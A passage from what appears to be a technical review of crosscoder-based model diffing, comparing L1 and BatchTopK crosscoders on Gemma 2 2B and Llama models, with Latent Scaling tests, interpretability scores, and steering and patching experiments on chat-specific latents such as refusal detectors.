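Minder and colleagues checked the ratios against actual error reduction. For each latent in the L1 crosscoder, they measured how much the scaled latent improves the fit to the target in each model, and found that the ratio of these improvements rises with the Latent Scaling ratio. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the relation follows largely from the formula. Substituting the best multiplier into the sum of squares shows that the scaled latent reduces it by

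$$\beta^2\lVert d\rVert^2\sum_i f_i^2 .$$

The vector and the activations are the same for both models, so the ratio of the two reductions is the square of the ratio of the multipliers. Dividing each reduction by its target's original size would weaken this relation somewhat but not remove it. The check confirms that the multipliers measure fit as intended, but it cannot show whether the base model uses the concept.

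By the same algebra, a latent at the error ratio limit of 0.2 reduces the base error 4% as much as it reduces the chat error. At the reconstruction ratio limit of 0.5, the figure is 25%, which is generous for a concept that is supposed to be absent. The derivation doesn't determine either limit, and different limits would change the number of chat-specific latents. Minder and colleagues compare crosscoders by counting the latents that pass at a range of limits, so the comparison doesn't depend on one choice.

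Gemma's chat activations are longer on average, so a concept that both models use in the same way can have a ratio somewhat below 1. This makes the fixed limits slightly easier to pass. The comparison with shared latents is less affected, because the difference in length applies to the shared latents too.

More basically, the test assumes that the concept has the same direction in both models. If the base model represents it at equal strength in a direction whose cosine similarity with $d$ is $c$, the base multiplier is scaled by $c$. A small rotation changes the multiplier little, but beyond 60 degrees the cosine falls below 0.5, and the test wrongly treats a decoupled concept as absent from the base reconstruction. The test misses a concept left in the base error only if the rotation exceeds about 78 degrees.

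Rotations that large seem to be uncommon in Gemma, since most shared latents in the L1 crosscoder have closely aligned decoder vectors, though in the BatchTopK crosscoder only 61% have a cosine similarity above 0.9. But Lindsey and colleagues found concepts with unrelated or opposed directions in Claude 3 Sonnet. If a crosscoder split such a concept into two one-sided latents, Latent Scaling would not detect the error.

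An opposed direction gives a negative multiplier, which would fall below any upper limit. Minder and colleagues therefore removed chat-only latents with negative base multipliers from their L1 analysis. There were 46 with a negative multiplier for the reconstruction and one for the error. These latents mostly had low maximum activations and improved the fit very little, and the team suspects they are artefacts of interactions between latents.

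Tokens where the latent is inactive add nothing to either sum, so a low ratio shows only that the base model lacks the direction on tokens where the chat-only latent fires. The base model may use the same direction on other inputs, as with the twins that fire in different contexts. Such a latent can pass the test even if chat training only changed when the model uses an existing concept. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this case from a new concept.

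Filtering can also discard real changes. Suppose a chat-only latent fires with equal strength on 100 tokens, and the base model also represents the concept on 60 of them. The latent's reconstruction ratio is 0.6, so it fails the test and is removed from the list of changes, even though only the chat model represents the concept on the other 40 tokens. Separate latents for the two groups of tokens would have preserved the real change, but Latent Scaling cannot split a latent after training. It also cannot recover a change for which the crosscoder never learned a latent.

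## BatchTopK crosscoders and the count of chat-only latents

Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling both arise because the L1 penalty increases with the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors. A BatchTopK crosscoder removes this penalty and limits the number of active latents directly. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced the method for SAEs of a single model, and Minder and colleagues applied it to crosscoders. On Gemma 2 2B, switching from L1 to BatchTopK reduced the number of chat-only latents from 3,176 to 134, but the BatchTopK crosscoder has more latents that look chat-specific under Latent Scaling.

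### How the crosscoder selects latents

An earlier design, the TopK SAE, keeps the $k$ largest activations on every token and sets the rest to zero. Bussmann and colleagues thought this fixed number was too rigid, because some tokens carry more information than others. Their rule, BatchTopK, keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ tokens, so the number kept can vary from token to token. In one SAE trained this way, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The marker that opens a text, which carries little information, accounted for a cluster of tokens with very few active latents.

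In a crosscoder, the ranking has to take account of two decoder vectors per latent. The encoder computes the activation $f_j(x_i)$ of each latent $j$ on each token $i$, as in the L1 version. The crosscoder then multiplies it by the summed decoder norms to get a score:

$$v_j(x_i)=f_j(x_i)\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ latent activations with the highest scores in the batch and sets all others to zero. The decoder uses the remaining latent activations, at their original values, to reconstruct both models' activations.

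The table shows a batch of three tokens with $k = 1$, so BatchTopK keeps three activations. Latents A and C have decoder norms of 1 for both models, and latent B has a base norm of 0.1 and a chat norm of 1. Each cell gives the activation and then the score, with the kept entries in bold.

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | **4, score 8.0** | **5, score 5.5** | 0, score 0 |
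| Token 2 | 1, score 2.0 | 0, score 0 | **3, score 6.0** |
| Token 3 | 0.5, score 1.0 | 1, score 1.1 | 1, score 2.0 |

Token 1 has two active latents, token 2 has one and token 3 has none, for an average of one per token. Latent B has the largest activation in the batch but only the third-highest score, because it contributes almost nothing to the base model.

As in the L1 penalty, including the norms also removes any benefit from shrinking the decoder vectors and enlarging the activations to compensate. Not every BatchTopK crosscoder includes the norms. Kassem and colleagues' formula averages the two models' encoder outputs and ranks those averages without weighting them by the norms.

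A latent that never ranks high enough is called dead. It contributes nothing to the reconstructions, so the reconstruction error produces no gradient to update it. To revive dead latents, Minder and colleagues add an auxiliary loss. They use the highest-ranking dead latents, typically 512, to reconstruct the part of each model's activations that the live latents miss, and add the error of this second reconstruction to the total loss with a weight of about 1/32.

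During training, whether a latent is active on a token depends partly on the other tokens in the batch. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a global threshold removes this dependence at inference, when a latent is active on a token if its score exceeds the threshold. Minder and colleagues estimate the threshold by taking the lowest surviving score in each batch (5.5 in the example) and averaging over many batches. The number of active latents still varies from token to token, but its average stays close to $k$.

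### Why both faults become less likely

In the one-dimensional example of shrinkage, the L1 penalty made the best decoder length shorter than the concept's true contribution and reduced a base contribution of 0.4 to zero. The BatchTopK loss has no such penalty, so the best length for an active latent equals the true contribution, and the base vector would keep its length of 0.4.

The decoder norms appear in the score, but BatchTopK uses the score only to select which activations to keep. The score isn't part of the loss, so it creates no gradient that shortens the decoder vectors.

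Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trace the problem to the L1 penalty's use of total activation strength as a stand-in for sparsity. They think other methods that directly control the number of active latents, such as TopK or JumpReLU (which zeroes activations below a learned threshold), would probably work about as well. If so, the fix doesn't require pooling the budget of active latents across a batch.

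BatchTopK makes decoupling less likely because it limits the number of active latents. In the earlier example, a shared latent had the same L1 cost, 14, as the pair of one-sided latents that could replace it. Under BatchTopK, the shared latent uses one of the $n \times k$ places in the batch, with a score of 14, while the pair uses two, with scores of 6 and 8. Both solutions give the same reconstructions, but the pair takes an extra place that another latent could use to reduce the error.

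A shared latent saves more activations the more often the two models use the concept on the same tokens. Suppose the concept is active in both models on 80 tokens, only in the chat model on 10, and only in the base model on 10. A dictionary with separate shared, chat-only and base-only latents uses 100 activations for these tokens. A dictionary with only the two one-sided latents uses 90 + 90 = 180. Adding the shared latent therefore saves 80 activations but takes up one more dictionary entry.

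If the models share the concept on only 5 of 100 tokens, the extra entry saves only 5 places and may not be worth having. Minder and colleagues expect BatchTopK to favour the three-latent solution, but note that dictionary size will limit this. BatchTopK should therefore prevent decoupling best where the overlap is large, which is also where a chat-only label would mislead most.

The trained crosscoder fits this account. The L1 version had 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with a cosine similarity above 0.9. For BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues found no pair above 0.9, even though they compared the chat-only latents with all latents whose norm score is below 0.6, a far larger pool than the base-only latents.

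### The counts for Gemma 2 2B

To compare L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders directly, Minder and colleagues trained one of each on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. Each had 73,728 latents, 32 times the activation dimension. They trained each for two passes over a dataset of 100 million tokens of web text and 100 million tokens of chat.

They aimed for an L0 of 100 in both crosscoders. With BatchTopK, they only had to set $k$ to 100. With L1, they had to adjust the penalty weight. The L0 was about 112 after the first pass, so they raised the weight from 0.04 to 0.041 for the second.

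| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents (norm score 0.9 to 1) | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only latents (0 to 0.1) | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents (0.4 to 0.6) | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Variance explained on validation data | 84.4% | 87.6% |

The BatchTopK crosscoder has fewer exclusive latents than the L1 crosscoder, but its reconstruction is better. With a similar number of active latents, it leaves 12.4% of the variance unexplained, against 15.6% for L1. Only one of its 134 chat-only labels is false by the Latent Scaling limit of 0.6, compared with about two thirds of those in the L1 crosscoder.

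The norm cutoff has a different effect in each crosscoder, because only the L1 penalty shortens weak base vectors and so pushes latents past the cutoff. We therefore can't conclude from the lower count that chat training added 134 concepts to Gemma instead of 3,176.

Some of the resulting drop in the count comes from correcting misclassifications. For example, a concept that the base model represents at half the chat model's strength no longer counts as chat-only.

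The same change can also remove a correct label. Suppose the latent for a new chat concept has a chat vector of length 1, and its direction overlaps with something else in the base model, so a base vector of length 0.25 reduces the base model's reconstruction error. The L1 penalty erases this base vector, and the latent scores 1.00. Under BatchTopK the vector remains, and the latent scores 0.875, just below the cutoff. The fall from 3,176 to 134 chat-only latents may include both correct and incorrect labels, but the counts alone don't give the proportions.

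### Comparing equal numbers of latents

To avoid relying on the cutoff, Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm scores to the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder. They counted how many in each group had Latent Scaling ratios below a series of thresholds. The BatchTopK group had more chat-specific latents at every threshold. Most latents in this group have norm scores below 0.9, so the usual cutoff would have excluded them.

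This result is a better reason to choose BatchTopK than the drop in the raw count. A crosscoder with fewer exclusive latents might have removed false labels only by putting everything in the shared group. The BatchTopK crosscoder has more of the latents an auditor is looking for, but many of them have base vectors too long to meet the cutoff.

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, latents with higher norm scores also tend to have lower values on both Latent Scaling ratios, as expected, with correlations of −0.73 and −0.87. In the L1 crosscoder, by contrast, ranking latents by norm gave substantially different results from ranking them by the error ratio.

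Some of this agreement follows from the training objective. Suppose that training has minimised the squared error. Latent $j$'s base decoder vector is then the one that best fits $y_i^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}$, the part of the base activation that the other latents leave unexplained:

$$d_j^{\text{base}}=\frac{\sum_i f_{j,i}\,y_i^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}}{\sum_i f_{j,i}^2}.$$

Substituting this into the formula for the Latent Scaling multiplier gives

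$$\beta^{\varepsilon,\text{base}}=\frac{d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot d_j^{\text{base}}}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}.$$

By the same reasoning, the chat multiplier is 1. The error ratio is therefore

$$\nu^{\varepsilon}=\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert}\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the latent's two decoder vectors. At the chat-only cutoff, the base norm is a fifth of the chat norm, so the error ratio can be at most 0.2, exactly the limit for a chat-specific latent.

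Real training only approximates this minimum, but the formula explains why Minder and colleagues found error ratios near zero for the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents. These low ratios are good evidence that no penalty has removed useful base vectors, but they add little independent evidence that the base model lacks the concepts, because a short base vector already implies a low ratio.

The reconstruction ratio, which tests for decoupling, is more informative on that point. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the ratios for chat-only latents don't overlap with those for shared latents. Unlike the L1 crosscoder, it also has no latents with negative base multipliers.

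The formula also gives one possible reason why a latent can fall below the norm cutoff and still appear chat-specific. If its base norm is 0.4 times its chat norm and the vectors' cosine similarity is 0.3, its norm score is only 0.8, but its error ratio is 0.12. The base vector might represent an unrelated concept that tends to occur on the same tokens, or the same concept in a rotated direction. In the second case, Latent Scaling would underestimate how much the two models share.

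The base and chat decoder vectors of shared latents are less closely aligned in the BatchTopK crosscoder than in the L1 crosscoder, so rotation may explain part of BatchTopK's advantage. The two crosscoders also started from different decoder norms, so the sparsity rule wasn't the only difference between them.

### Results for Llama and for narrower fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues repeated the comparison on the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two versions of each model represent some chat-template tokens very differently, so the team replaced several of these tokens with ordinary ones, such as line breaks and a row of hash signs.

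For Llama 3.2 1B, the L1 crosscoder had an L0 of 110 and the BatchTopK crosscoder a $k$ of 100, which put BatchTopK at a slight disadvantage. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 201 and 200. BatchTopK explained 81.5% of the variance on both model pairs, about five percentage points more than L1.

The table adds the two narrower comparisons, in which a medical or reasoning model replaces the chat model. The last four columns count latents whose ratio is below each threshold, with BatchTopK first and L1 second. These counts aren't limited to the matched groups, which is why one of Gemma's exceeds 3,176.

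| Models compared | BatchTopK latents exclusive to the fine-tuned model | Of these, ratio above 0.6 | Below 0.2 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.6 | Below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 134 | 1 (0.7%) | 301 / 13 | 979 / 201 | 2,035 / 982 | 3,269 / 2,970 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 17 | 2 (11.8%) | 137 / 24 | 517 / 236 | 1,109 / 790 | 1,990 / 1,330 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 97 | 13 (13.4%) | 382 / 234 | 1,263 / 765 | 2,073 / 1,594 | 2,848 / 2,440 |
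| Gemma 2 2B chat and medical version | 0 | 0 | 13 / 7 | 55 / 21 | 158 / 35 | 529 / 204 |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after more reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 22 / 2 | 127 / 24 |

BatchTopK has more chat-only latents than L1 in every comparison except one, where both have none. Below the strictest threshold, it has about 23 times as many as L1 for Gemma, nearly six times as many for Llama 3.2 1B and 1.6 times as many for Llama 3.1 8B. The lead is smallest on the largest model, but three chat models from two families are too few to show whether size is the reason. The team also used only 10 million tokens to compute the ratios for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 50 million for Gemma.

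The norm label also looks less reliable on the Llama pairs than on Gemma, which has a single false label. On both Llama pairs, more than a tenth of the BatchTopK labels are false, though the counts are small. That is still a smaller share than for L1, where about half or more of the labels on the same pairs are false.

The strict cutoff is a greater problem. For Llama 3.2 1B, 137 latents have a ratio below 0.2, but only 17 have a norm score of at least 0.9. On the medical model, the BatchTopK crosscoder has 13 latents with a ratio below 0.2, but none are exclusive by norm. A researcher who checked only the norms would find no sign that the medical training had added anything. With BatchTopK, it therefore makes sense to use the norm score to rank latents and Latent Scaling to decide which ones count as specific.

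### Scoring variants and training choices

The score uses the sum of the two decoder norms, the same sum that caused trouble in the L1 penalty. Minder and colleagues tried replacing it with the norm of the combined decoder vector:

$$v'_j(x_i)=f_j(x_i)\sqrt{\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert^2+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}.$$

For a shared latent with a decoder norm of 1 in each model, this lowers the score per unit of activation from 2 to about 1.41. A one-sided latent with a norm of 1 scores 1 either way, so the change improves its rank relative to shared latents. But the variant didn't produce more chat-specific latents, and neither did one that ranked latents separately for each model.

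The same substitution removed all exclusive latents under an L1 penalty. The L1 penalty acts directly on the lengths of the decoder vectors, while BatchTopK uses these lengths only to rank activations.

The initial norm of the decoder vectors mattered more. Minder and colleagues initialized each crosscoder with the same weights for both models, so every latent began as shared and could become exclusive to one model only through training. For Gemma, they used initial decoder norms of 0.05 in the L1 crosscoder and 1.0 in the BatchTopK crosscoder, a choice they describe as crucial for convergence. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Llama 3.1 8B needed an initial norm of 0.3, and they recommend tuning this value for each new setup.

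The Llama 3.1 8B crosscoder also needed a gradual reduction in $k$, from 1,000 active latents per token to 200 over the first 5,000 steps. Minder and colleagues recommend this schedule to prevent dead latents. A large initial $k$ lets more latents take part in the reconstruction early on, including low-ranking ones that might otherwise never become active.

When the two models' activations differ in length, the scores can also be biased towards one model, since longer activations require longer decoder vectors. Jiralerspong and Bricken, who trained BatchTopK crosscoders with $k = 200$ on 100 million pairs of activations, rescaled both models' activations to the same median length so that each contributed equally. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), which compares standard networks with mixture-of-experts models that use only some of their parameters on each token,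 also adopts BatchTopK but designates some latents in advance as shared.

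## Whether chat-only latents are interpretable and drive chat behaviour

Exclusivity, interpretability and causal effect need separate tests. A latent that passes the Latent Scaling test may still be of little use to an auditor, because it may fire on unrelated tokens or track a clear concept without affecting the chat model's answers. A latent can also be interpretable but fail the test. For example, Minder and colleagues found a latent in their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B that fires on sensitive ethical questions requiring a balanced answer. Its meaning is fairly clear and its norm score is 0.96, but its reconstruction ratio is 0.59, above the limit of 0.5 for a chat-specific latent.

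Work on ordinary SAEs shows that interpretability is also a poor guide to causal effect. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models, including Gemma 2 2B. They ranked the SAEs by how well a language model could explain their latents, and again by how well the latents worked for steering, which means adding a latent's decoder vector to a model's activations to change its output. The rank correlation was only 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the 30 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the correlation was 0.22. When the team kept only the latents with the largest effect on the model's next-token predictions, the correlation fell to about zero.

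Most explanations of a latent describe the text that activates it, but its effect on the output can be quite different. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that latents that fire on the words they represent are relatively ineffective for steering, even when they look relevant, and that latents that make the model produce those words work much better.

### Automated interpretability scores

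Minder and colleagues had thousands of latents, too many to assess by hand, so they adapted a scoring method from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They sorted the texts that activate a latent into three groups by activation strength and showed Llama 3.3 70B ten texts from each group. The model wrote a short explanation of what the latent detects, then used it to pick out new activating texts that were mixed with non-activating ones. Latents scored higher when the model picked more accurately.

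The original method uses random non-activating texts. Minder and colleagues instead used a separate model that measures similarity to choose texts close in meaning to the activating ones, which makes the task harder. For a latent that fires on requests for a summary, the vague explanation "instructions about a text" would be enough to reject random web pages, but not requests to critique or rewrite a text.

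They scored the interpretability of the 3,176 latents from each crosscoder that they had used to compare the counts. They then ranked each group by the two Latent Scaling ratios combined and compared scores along the ranking. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest ratios, which are the least specific to the chat model, had the lowest interpretability scores. Those with the lowest ratios scored about as well as the BatchTopK latents, whose scores varied little across the ranking. Filtering an L1 crosscoder with Latent Scaling should therefore also remove many of the hard-to-interpret latents.

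It is unclear why false exclusivity should make a latent harder to interpret, because if the L1 penalty splits a clear concept into a chat-only and a base-only latent, both could be as clear as the original. Frequency may be part of the explanation, since L1 latents with high error ratios also tend to fire often, and a latent that fires on many kinds of text is hard to describe in a sentence. The flat BatchTopK scores show that a latent can be easy to interpret without being specific to the chat model.

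A high automated interpretability score doesn't prove that a latent represents something the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights, and the two sets of SAEs received similar scores in many settings. The latents from the random models tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens, which makes them easy to explain. Minder and colleagues compare latents from the same two trained models, so this problem affects the difference between their groups less than it affects the absolute scores.

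### Latents for refusals, false claims and personal questions

Minder and colleagues interpreted individual latents by reading texts from five ranges of activation strength, guessing what each latent detects, and testing the guess on prompts they wrote. Several of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 chat-only latents relate to refusals. The table gives the maximum activation of four of them on four prompts.

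| What the latent seems to detect | "How to build a bomb?" | "Why are men so evil?" | "I really don't like french people." | "Should sex hurt?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful content in the user's message | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Stereotypes and prejudice | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |
| Sensitive content in general | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

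The chat model seems to have separate signals for several reasons for caution at this layer, rather than one general signal to refuse. Another latent fires after the assistant has refused. Its activation reaches 44.8 when the assistant declines to insult Swiss people and 29.1 when it refuses to answer a harmless question about where Paris is, so the latent seems to track the refusal itself rather than the harmfulness of the request.

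Other latents respond to false claims and to questions about the model. Dumas and colleagues show that one activates at 48.0 on a statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and at 0 on a statement that it is in Paris. Another reaches 57.1 on a question about when the model was scared, but only 15.7 on a question about when people are scared. A third responds to questions beyond the model's knowledge, reaching 52.4 on a question about the current price of gold and staying at 0 on a question about what determines that price.

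These paired prompts are better evidence than a list of strongly activating texts, because they rule out simple alternatives such as a latent for the Eiffel Tower or for gold. The false-claim latent might still respond to any surprising combination of words, and a true but surprising statement would help to test that. The team also chose these examples for being interesting, so they don't show how many of the 134 latents are equally clear.

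The examples are also not equally exclusive to the chat model. All have error ratios close to zero, as expected from their short base vectors, but their reconstruction ratios are 0.22 for harmful instructions, 0.33 for false claims and 0.43 for personal questions. The last figure is among the highest of the 134 latents, so the base model may already represent something related to personal questions, though interference from other latents could also produce a high ratio.

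The L1 crosscoder contains similar latents for the limits of the model's knowledge and for questions about Gemma itself, and both meet the thresholds for chat-specific latents. Because they appear in two crosscoders with different sparsity rules, they are less likely to be artefacts of one training objective.

### Steering a harmless prompt

To test whether the refusal latents affect the model's answers, Minder and colleagues steered the chat model on the prompt "How do I make cheese?" At every token of the prompt, they added a multiple of the latent's chat decoder vector to the activation at layer 13:

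$$h^{\text{chat}}\leftarrow h^{\text{chat}}+\alpha\,a_j^{\max}\,d_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

Here $a_j^{\max}$ is the latent's highest activation on the validation data, so $\alpha=1$ adds the latent at that strength. The model then generated its answer without further intervention.

With the latent for harmful instructions at $\alpha=1$, the model wrote that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the latent for stereotypes at $\alpha=5$, it wrote that stereotypes about the topic are harmful. In both cases it then discussed how to make cheese. Each refusal matches its latent's interpretation, which would be unlikely if the vectors disrupted the model only because they were large.

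The experiment, however, used only two latents and one prompt. The second latent also needed five times its highest observed activation to work well, so the result is little evidence of its effect at normal strength. Even a clear steering effect shows only that adding the direction can cause a refusal. Removing the latent and checking whether the refusal disappears would test whether the model relies on it when refusing a real request. Kassem and colleagues test steering in both directions and show, for example, that negative steering suppresses a behaviour that positive steering induces.

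### Patching chat latents into the base model

A larger experiment measures how much of the difference between the two models a set of latents accounts for. Minder and colleagues start with the base model's activation at layer 13. For each latent in a chosen set $S$, they remove its contribution to the base model and add its contribution to the chat model:

$$h_S=h^{\text{base}}+\sum_{j\in S}f_j\left(d_j^{\text{chat}}-d_j^{\text{base}}\right).$$

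They then run this patched activation through the remaining layers of the chat model and compare the resulting next-token probabilities with the chat model's normal ones. Their measure is the KL divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If $D_S$ is the divergence with the patch and $D_{\varnothing}$ the divergence with the unpatched base activation, the share of the gap that the latents close is

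$$1-\frac{D_S}{D_{\varnothing}}.$$

The later layers always come from the chat model, so the experiment covers only differences already present in the activations at layer 13.

The team used 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. Patching in all the latents closed 59% of the gap over full answers and 78% over the second through tenth tokens. The divergence is much higher near the start of an answer than over the full answer, probably because the first few words often determine whether the model complies or refuses, and later tokens are easier to predict from the text already written.

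To test the norm score, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest scores and split them in half. On the early tokens, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half only 6%. The top half has 1,588 latents, about 2% of the dictionary, but closed nearly two thirds as much of the gap as the whole dictionary did. Most of these latents score below the 0.9 cutoff for the chat-only label, so the result is stronger evidence for the norm score as a ranking than for the 134 chat-only labels.

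Part of the contrast between the halves follows from the patch formula. A latent with two identical decoder vectors adds nothing, because its base and chat contributions cancel. Latents with higher norm scores have a larger difference between the two vectors relative to their chat norm, so they tend to change the activation more, even if their concepts matter no more to the chat model's behaviour.

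In the L1 crosscoder, the norm score did not separate the more effective latents from the less effective ones. All 3,176 latents have scores between 0.9 and 1, and shrinkage has pushed many of them to the top of that range. Latent Scaling did separate them, and the half with lower ratios closed more of the gap, as expected. This is better evidence for Latent Scaling than the BatchTopK result is for the norm score, because every latent here has a short base vector and the cancellation hardly matters.

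Latent Decoupling helps to explain why the norm score fails. Suppose that both models represent a concept at strength 1, but the crosscoder has split it into a chat-only and a base-only latent. Patching the chat-only latent into the base activation raises the concept's strength from 1 to 2, which moves the activation away from the chat model's. The latent's norm score of 1.00 puts it in the top half, but its high reconstruction ratio would tend to put it in the bottom half under Latent Scaling.

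Minder and colleagues repeated the L1 experiment on 700,000 tokens from a public collection of chatbot conversations and found a similar pattern. Other models wrote the answers, so the pattern doesn't depend on text in Gemma's own style.

### The role of chat template tokens

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents have most of their activity on the chat template's special tokens, and 67% have at least a third of it there. The share is 97% for the latent that fires after a refusal and 27% for the one that detects requests for harmful instructions.

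Two latents detect false claims by the user. One has only 16% of its activations on template tokens, while the other has 48% and the highest norm score of all the chat-only latents. This would make sense if the chat model detects a false claim as it processes the message, then carries that information to the template tokens just before its answer. Template tokens have no content of their own and appear in the same place in every conversation, which makes them convenient for storing a summary of the request.

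To test how much template tokens matter, Minder and colleagues made a patch that uses the chat model's activations on those tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. They left the first token of the answer out of the early-token comparison because the model predicts it from a template token, where the patch contains the chat model's true activation. Including it would have given this patch an unfair advantage over patches built from latents. Dumas and colleagues list the importance of template tokens among the patterns that chat training creates.

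The template patch copies the whole chat activation at the template tokens, including anything the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. It can therefore show that information important for chat behaviour is concentrated on these tokens, but not that the chat-only latents capture it.

Template tokens also make it harder to tell whether a concept is exclusive to the chat model. If a latent fires almost entirely on these tokens, a low Latent Scaling ratio means only that the base model lacks the concept at those positions. The base model may still represent the concept on the words of the request. In that case, chat training has taught the model to carry a concept it already had forward to the template.

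### Chat behaviour outside the latents

The crosscoder's reconstruction misses much of what makes the chat model behave differently. Dumas and colleagues ran the patching test with the full reconstruction of the difference between the two models' activations, and again with only the part of the difference that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct. Each patch closed about 60% of the gap.

The two figures can add up to more than 100% because the KL divergence does not fall in proportion to the size of the correction. If the chat model gives a refusal a probability of 0.9 and the unpatched base activation gives it 0.5, a patch that raises the probability to 0.7 closes half the gap in probability but roughly 70% of the gap in KL divergence, and two different patches could each do this. The 60% figure therefore doesn't mean that the crosscoder has captured 60% of the difference in behaviour. By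 this measure, its error contains as much relevant information as its latents do.

When Dumas and colleagues patched in only the most chat-specific crosscoder latents, those with a Latent Scaling ratio below 0.3 or 0.6, they closed about 10 to 20% of the gap. An SAE trained directly on the difference between the two models' activations closed more. Latents that both models share, but with somewhat different decoder vectors, must account for much of the 60% that the full reconstruction closed. An auditor who reads only the chat-specific latents would miss these differences and everything in the reconstruction error.

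The example latents and the patching results come from one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small model by current standards. The latent counts for the larger Llama 3.1 8B do not show whether its latents are as interpretable or affect its answers as much.

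## The bias toward shared latents and designated shared latents

A crosscoder can also make the opposite error to false exclusivity, favouring shared latents so strongly that too few latents represent real differences between the models. A shared latent reduces the reconstruction errors of both models, while an exclusive latent takes up the same space in the dictionary and reduces the error of only one. Training therefore tends to keep an exclusive latent only if it fires often, and some of these latents end up representing several unrelated concepts.

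### Why a shared latent is worth more

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' explanation of the bias comes down to a short calculation for the L1 crosscoder. Suppose that each time a latent fires, it reduces one model's error by $g$ and adds $c$ to the sparsity penalty. If it fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, its average net benefit is

$$p\,(g-c)\ \text{ if exclusive},\qquad 2p\,(g-c)\ \text{ if shared}.$$

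A latent shared by both models incurs twice the sparsity penalty of a latent used by one, because the penalty sums the two decoder norms, but it also removes twice as much reconstruction error. So if a latent reduces the total loss when one model uses it, it reduces the loss by twice as much when both do.

This would hardly matter in a very large dictionary, where every useful latent could have an entry. When the dictionary is too small, an exclusive latent must fire on twice as many tokens to be as useful as a shared one. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues think real crosscoders have dictionaries that are too small, because even their largest SAEs fall far short of capturing everything in a model.

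Training can produce frequently firing exclusive latents in two ways. It can keep latents for common concepts and omit those for rare ones. This hides changes, but the remaining latents are easy to interpret. Or it can merge several concepts into one latent, which makes it polysemantic (it fires in unrelated contexts).

Merging can raise a latent's activation density, the fraction of tokens on which it fires, by much more than a factor of two. Suppose $n$ chat-only concepts of equal strength occur on different tokens, and any two of their directions have a cosine similarity of $s$. A latent that points in their average direction removes a fraction $(1+(n-1)s)/n$ of the squared error on each of these tokens. Across all the concepts, it removes $1+(n-1)s$ times as much error as a latent for one of them. If $s$ is 0.1, merging eleven concepts doubles the error removed. The merged latent then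 removes as much error as a shared latent for a single concept, but it fires eleven times as often and removes only 18% of the error each time. This example leaves out the sparsity penalty, which would make merging less attractive.

BatchTopK has no such penalty, but it has the same bias when it selects latents. Minder and colleagues give an example in which one latent would reduce the error by 0.6 in each model and another by 1.0 in the chat model alone. If only one more latent can be selected in the batch, BatchTopK selects the shared one because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the other latent matters more to the chat model.

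The BatchTopK score uses the summed decoder norms, which favours shared latents even more than the reconstruction error does. A latent that adds a vector of length 0.6 to both reconstructions scores 1.2, while one that adds a vector of length 1.0 to a single reconstruction scores 1.0. If no other latent covers these parts of the activations, the first removes a squared error of 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 and the second removes 1.0, so the score ranks the less useful latent higher. Scoring by the norm of the combined decoder vector would reverse the order, with scores of 0.85 and 1.0. But Minder and colleagues found no more chat-specific latents with that variant, so this extra advantage for shared latents probably makes little difference on Gemma 2 2B.

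### Evidence from activation density

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed the problem when they compared a base model, similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller, with a helpful-only version. Fine-tuning had taught this version to follow requests but not to refuse harmful ones. The exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as the shared ones. Some of the exclusive latents had a clear meaning, but many fired in seemingly unrelated contexts.

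To find the cause, the team used a known set of shared and exclusive concepts to generate synthetic activations for two models, then trained crosscoders on those activations. The table gives two of the settings.

| | Large dictionary | Small dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | 300 | 500 |
| Exclusive concepts | 75 per model | 100 per model |
| All concepts | 450 | 700 |
| Latents in the dictionary | 4,096 | 1,024 |
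| Latents per concept | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Are exclusive latents denser than shared ones? | No | Yes |

The density gap appears in the small dictionary but not the large one, so it probably comes from the crosscoder rather than from how the team generated the data. This fits the explanation that latents are scarce.

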